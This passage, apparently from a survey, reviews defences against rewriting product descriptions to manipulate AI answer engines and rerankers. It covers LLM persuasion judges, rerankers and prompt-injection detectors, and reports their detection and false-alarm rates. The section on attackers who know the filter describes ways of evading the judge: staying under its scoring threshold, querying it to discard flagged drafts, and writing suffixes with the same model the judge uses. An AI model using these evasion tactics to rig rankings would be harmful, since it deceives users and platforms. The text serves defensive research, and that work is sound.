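The judge in *SCI-Defense* looks for persuasion. It scores each description from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, social proof, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. In practice the strongest device decides the result. If its score m is at least 0.65, the description receives at least

0.5 + 0.6 (m − 0.65)

and the platform demotes it if the total reaches 0.55. A device that scores 0.7 gives 0.53 and passes, while one that scores 0.8 gives 0.59 and triggers a flag. The platform can therefore usually tell a seller which device caused the demotion.

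On 1,152 texts written with CORE, the full detector flagged 1.2% of honest descriptions and blocked 449 of the 467 edits that had lifted their target into the top three. In a smaller test, the detector and truncating every description to 500 characters each blocked 104 of 105 successful edits. But truncation pushed 4.5% of all the honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for the detector.

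Results for other methods were much worse. The judge flagged none of 1,776 published StealthRank texts, although GEO-BENCH's judge flags every StealthRank edit. The detector as a whole flagged 3% of rewrites with added statistics, compared with 74% for GEO-BENCH's judge. The detector allows fewer false alarms, which explains some of the difference, but the two judges' prompts also differ. GEO-BENCH's prompt mentions garbled text and instructions to the AI, while the other covers only persuasion. Whether a judge flags a text depends heavily on how the platform defines manipulation in the prompt.

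The detector already runs at TopCited.ai, the platform built from CORE. Some of CORE's authors helped develop it, so they have an interest in both the attack and the defence.

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* trains a small reranker on pairs of documents to prefer the original over a version rewritten to attract citations. It then gives the answering model written guidance on how to treat the remaining sources. Together, the reranker and guidance reduced the share of answers that used a rewritten document from 50.3% to 6.2%. These figures measure whether the answer relied on the document, not where the document ranked.

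The rewrites in that test were meant to keep the original facts, so the reranker demotes documents for the way they are written. All the honest documents were unrewritten web pages, and the test therefore doesn't measure how often the defence would demote an accurate page that a seller had tidied up with a language model.

Yin and colleagues found that no ready-made defence worked against all seven of the attacks they tested on product listings. A small prompt-injection detector did much better after they trained it further on a few examples of the attacks, reaching an *F1 score* of 97.3%. This score is high only if a detector finds most attacks and most of its flags are correct. Training on known attacks may not prepare a detector for new kinds of text.

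### Attackers who know the filter

No attacker in GEO-BENCH optimised its text against the judge, as Nimase and colleagues acknowledge, so the residual gains may be underestimates. A seller who could query the judge could discard flagged drafts and continue the search with the rest.

Results from the two tree search attackers suggest there is room for this. Neither attacker had seen the judge, and they gained almost the same amount, but the judge flagged 60% of the Llama attacker's suffixes and 22% of the Qwen attacker's. The Qwen attacker and the judge are the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, so the judge may flag text in its own style less often. In that case, a seller would only have to guess which model the platform uses and write suffixes with it to avoid some of the flags.

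Better instructions for the judge may not be enough. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested GPT-4o as a judge of whether passages were relevant to a query. When they added instructions to mark down passages with harmful or unrelated content, injected text fooled the judge less often, but its success rate remained high, and the judge's ratings moved further from human assessors' ratings. Judging relevance is a different task from detecting manipulation, so this is only indirect evidence about GEO-BENCH's judge.

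*SCI-Defense* also lacks a full test against an attacker who knows the defence, but one experiment comes close. The researchers shortened CORE's texts until the edited descriptions were no longer than honest ones. The targets then reached the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, compared with 51% for the full texts. The detector lowered this only to 15–19%, so it missed most of the shortened texts that succeeded. However, 16.5% of targets across the whole test set were in the top three without any edit, so the shortened texts may have had little effect to detect.
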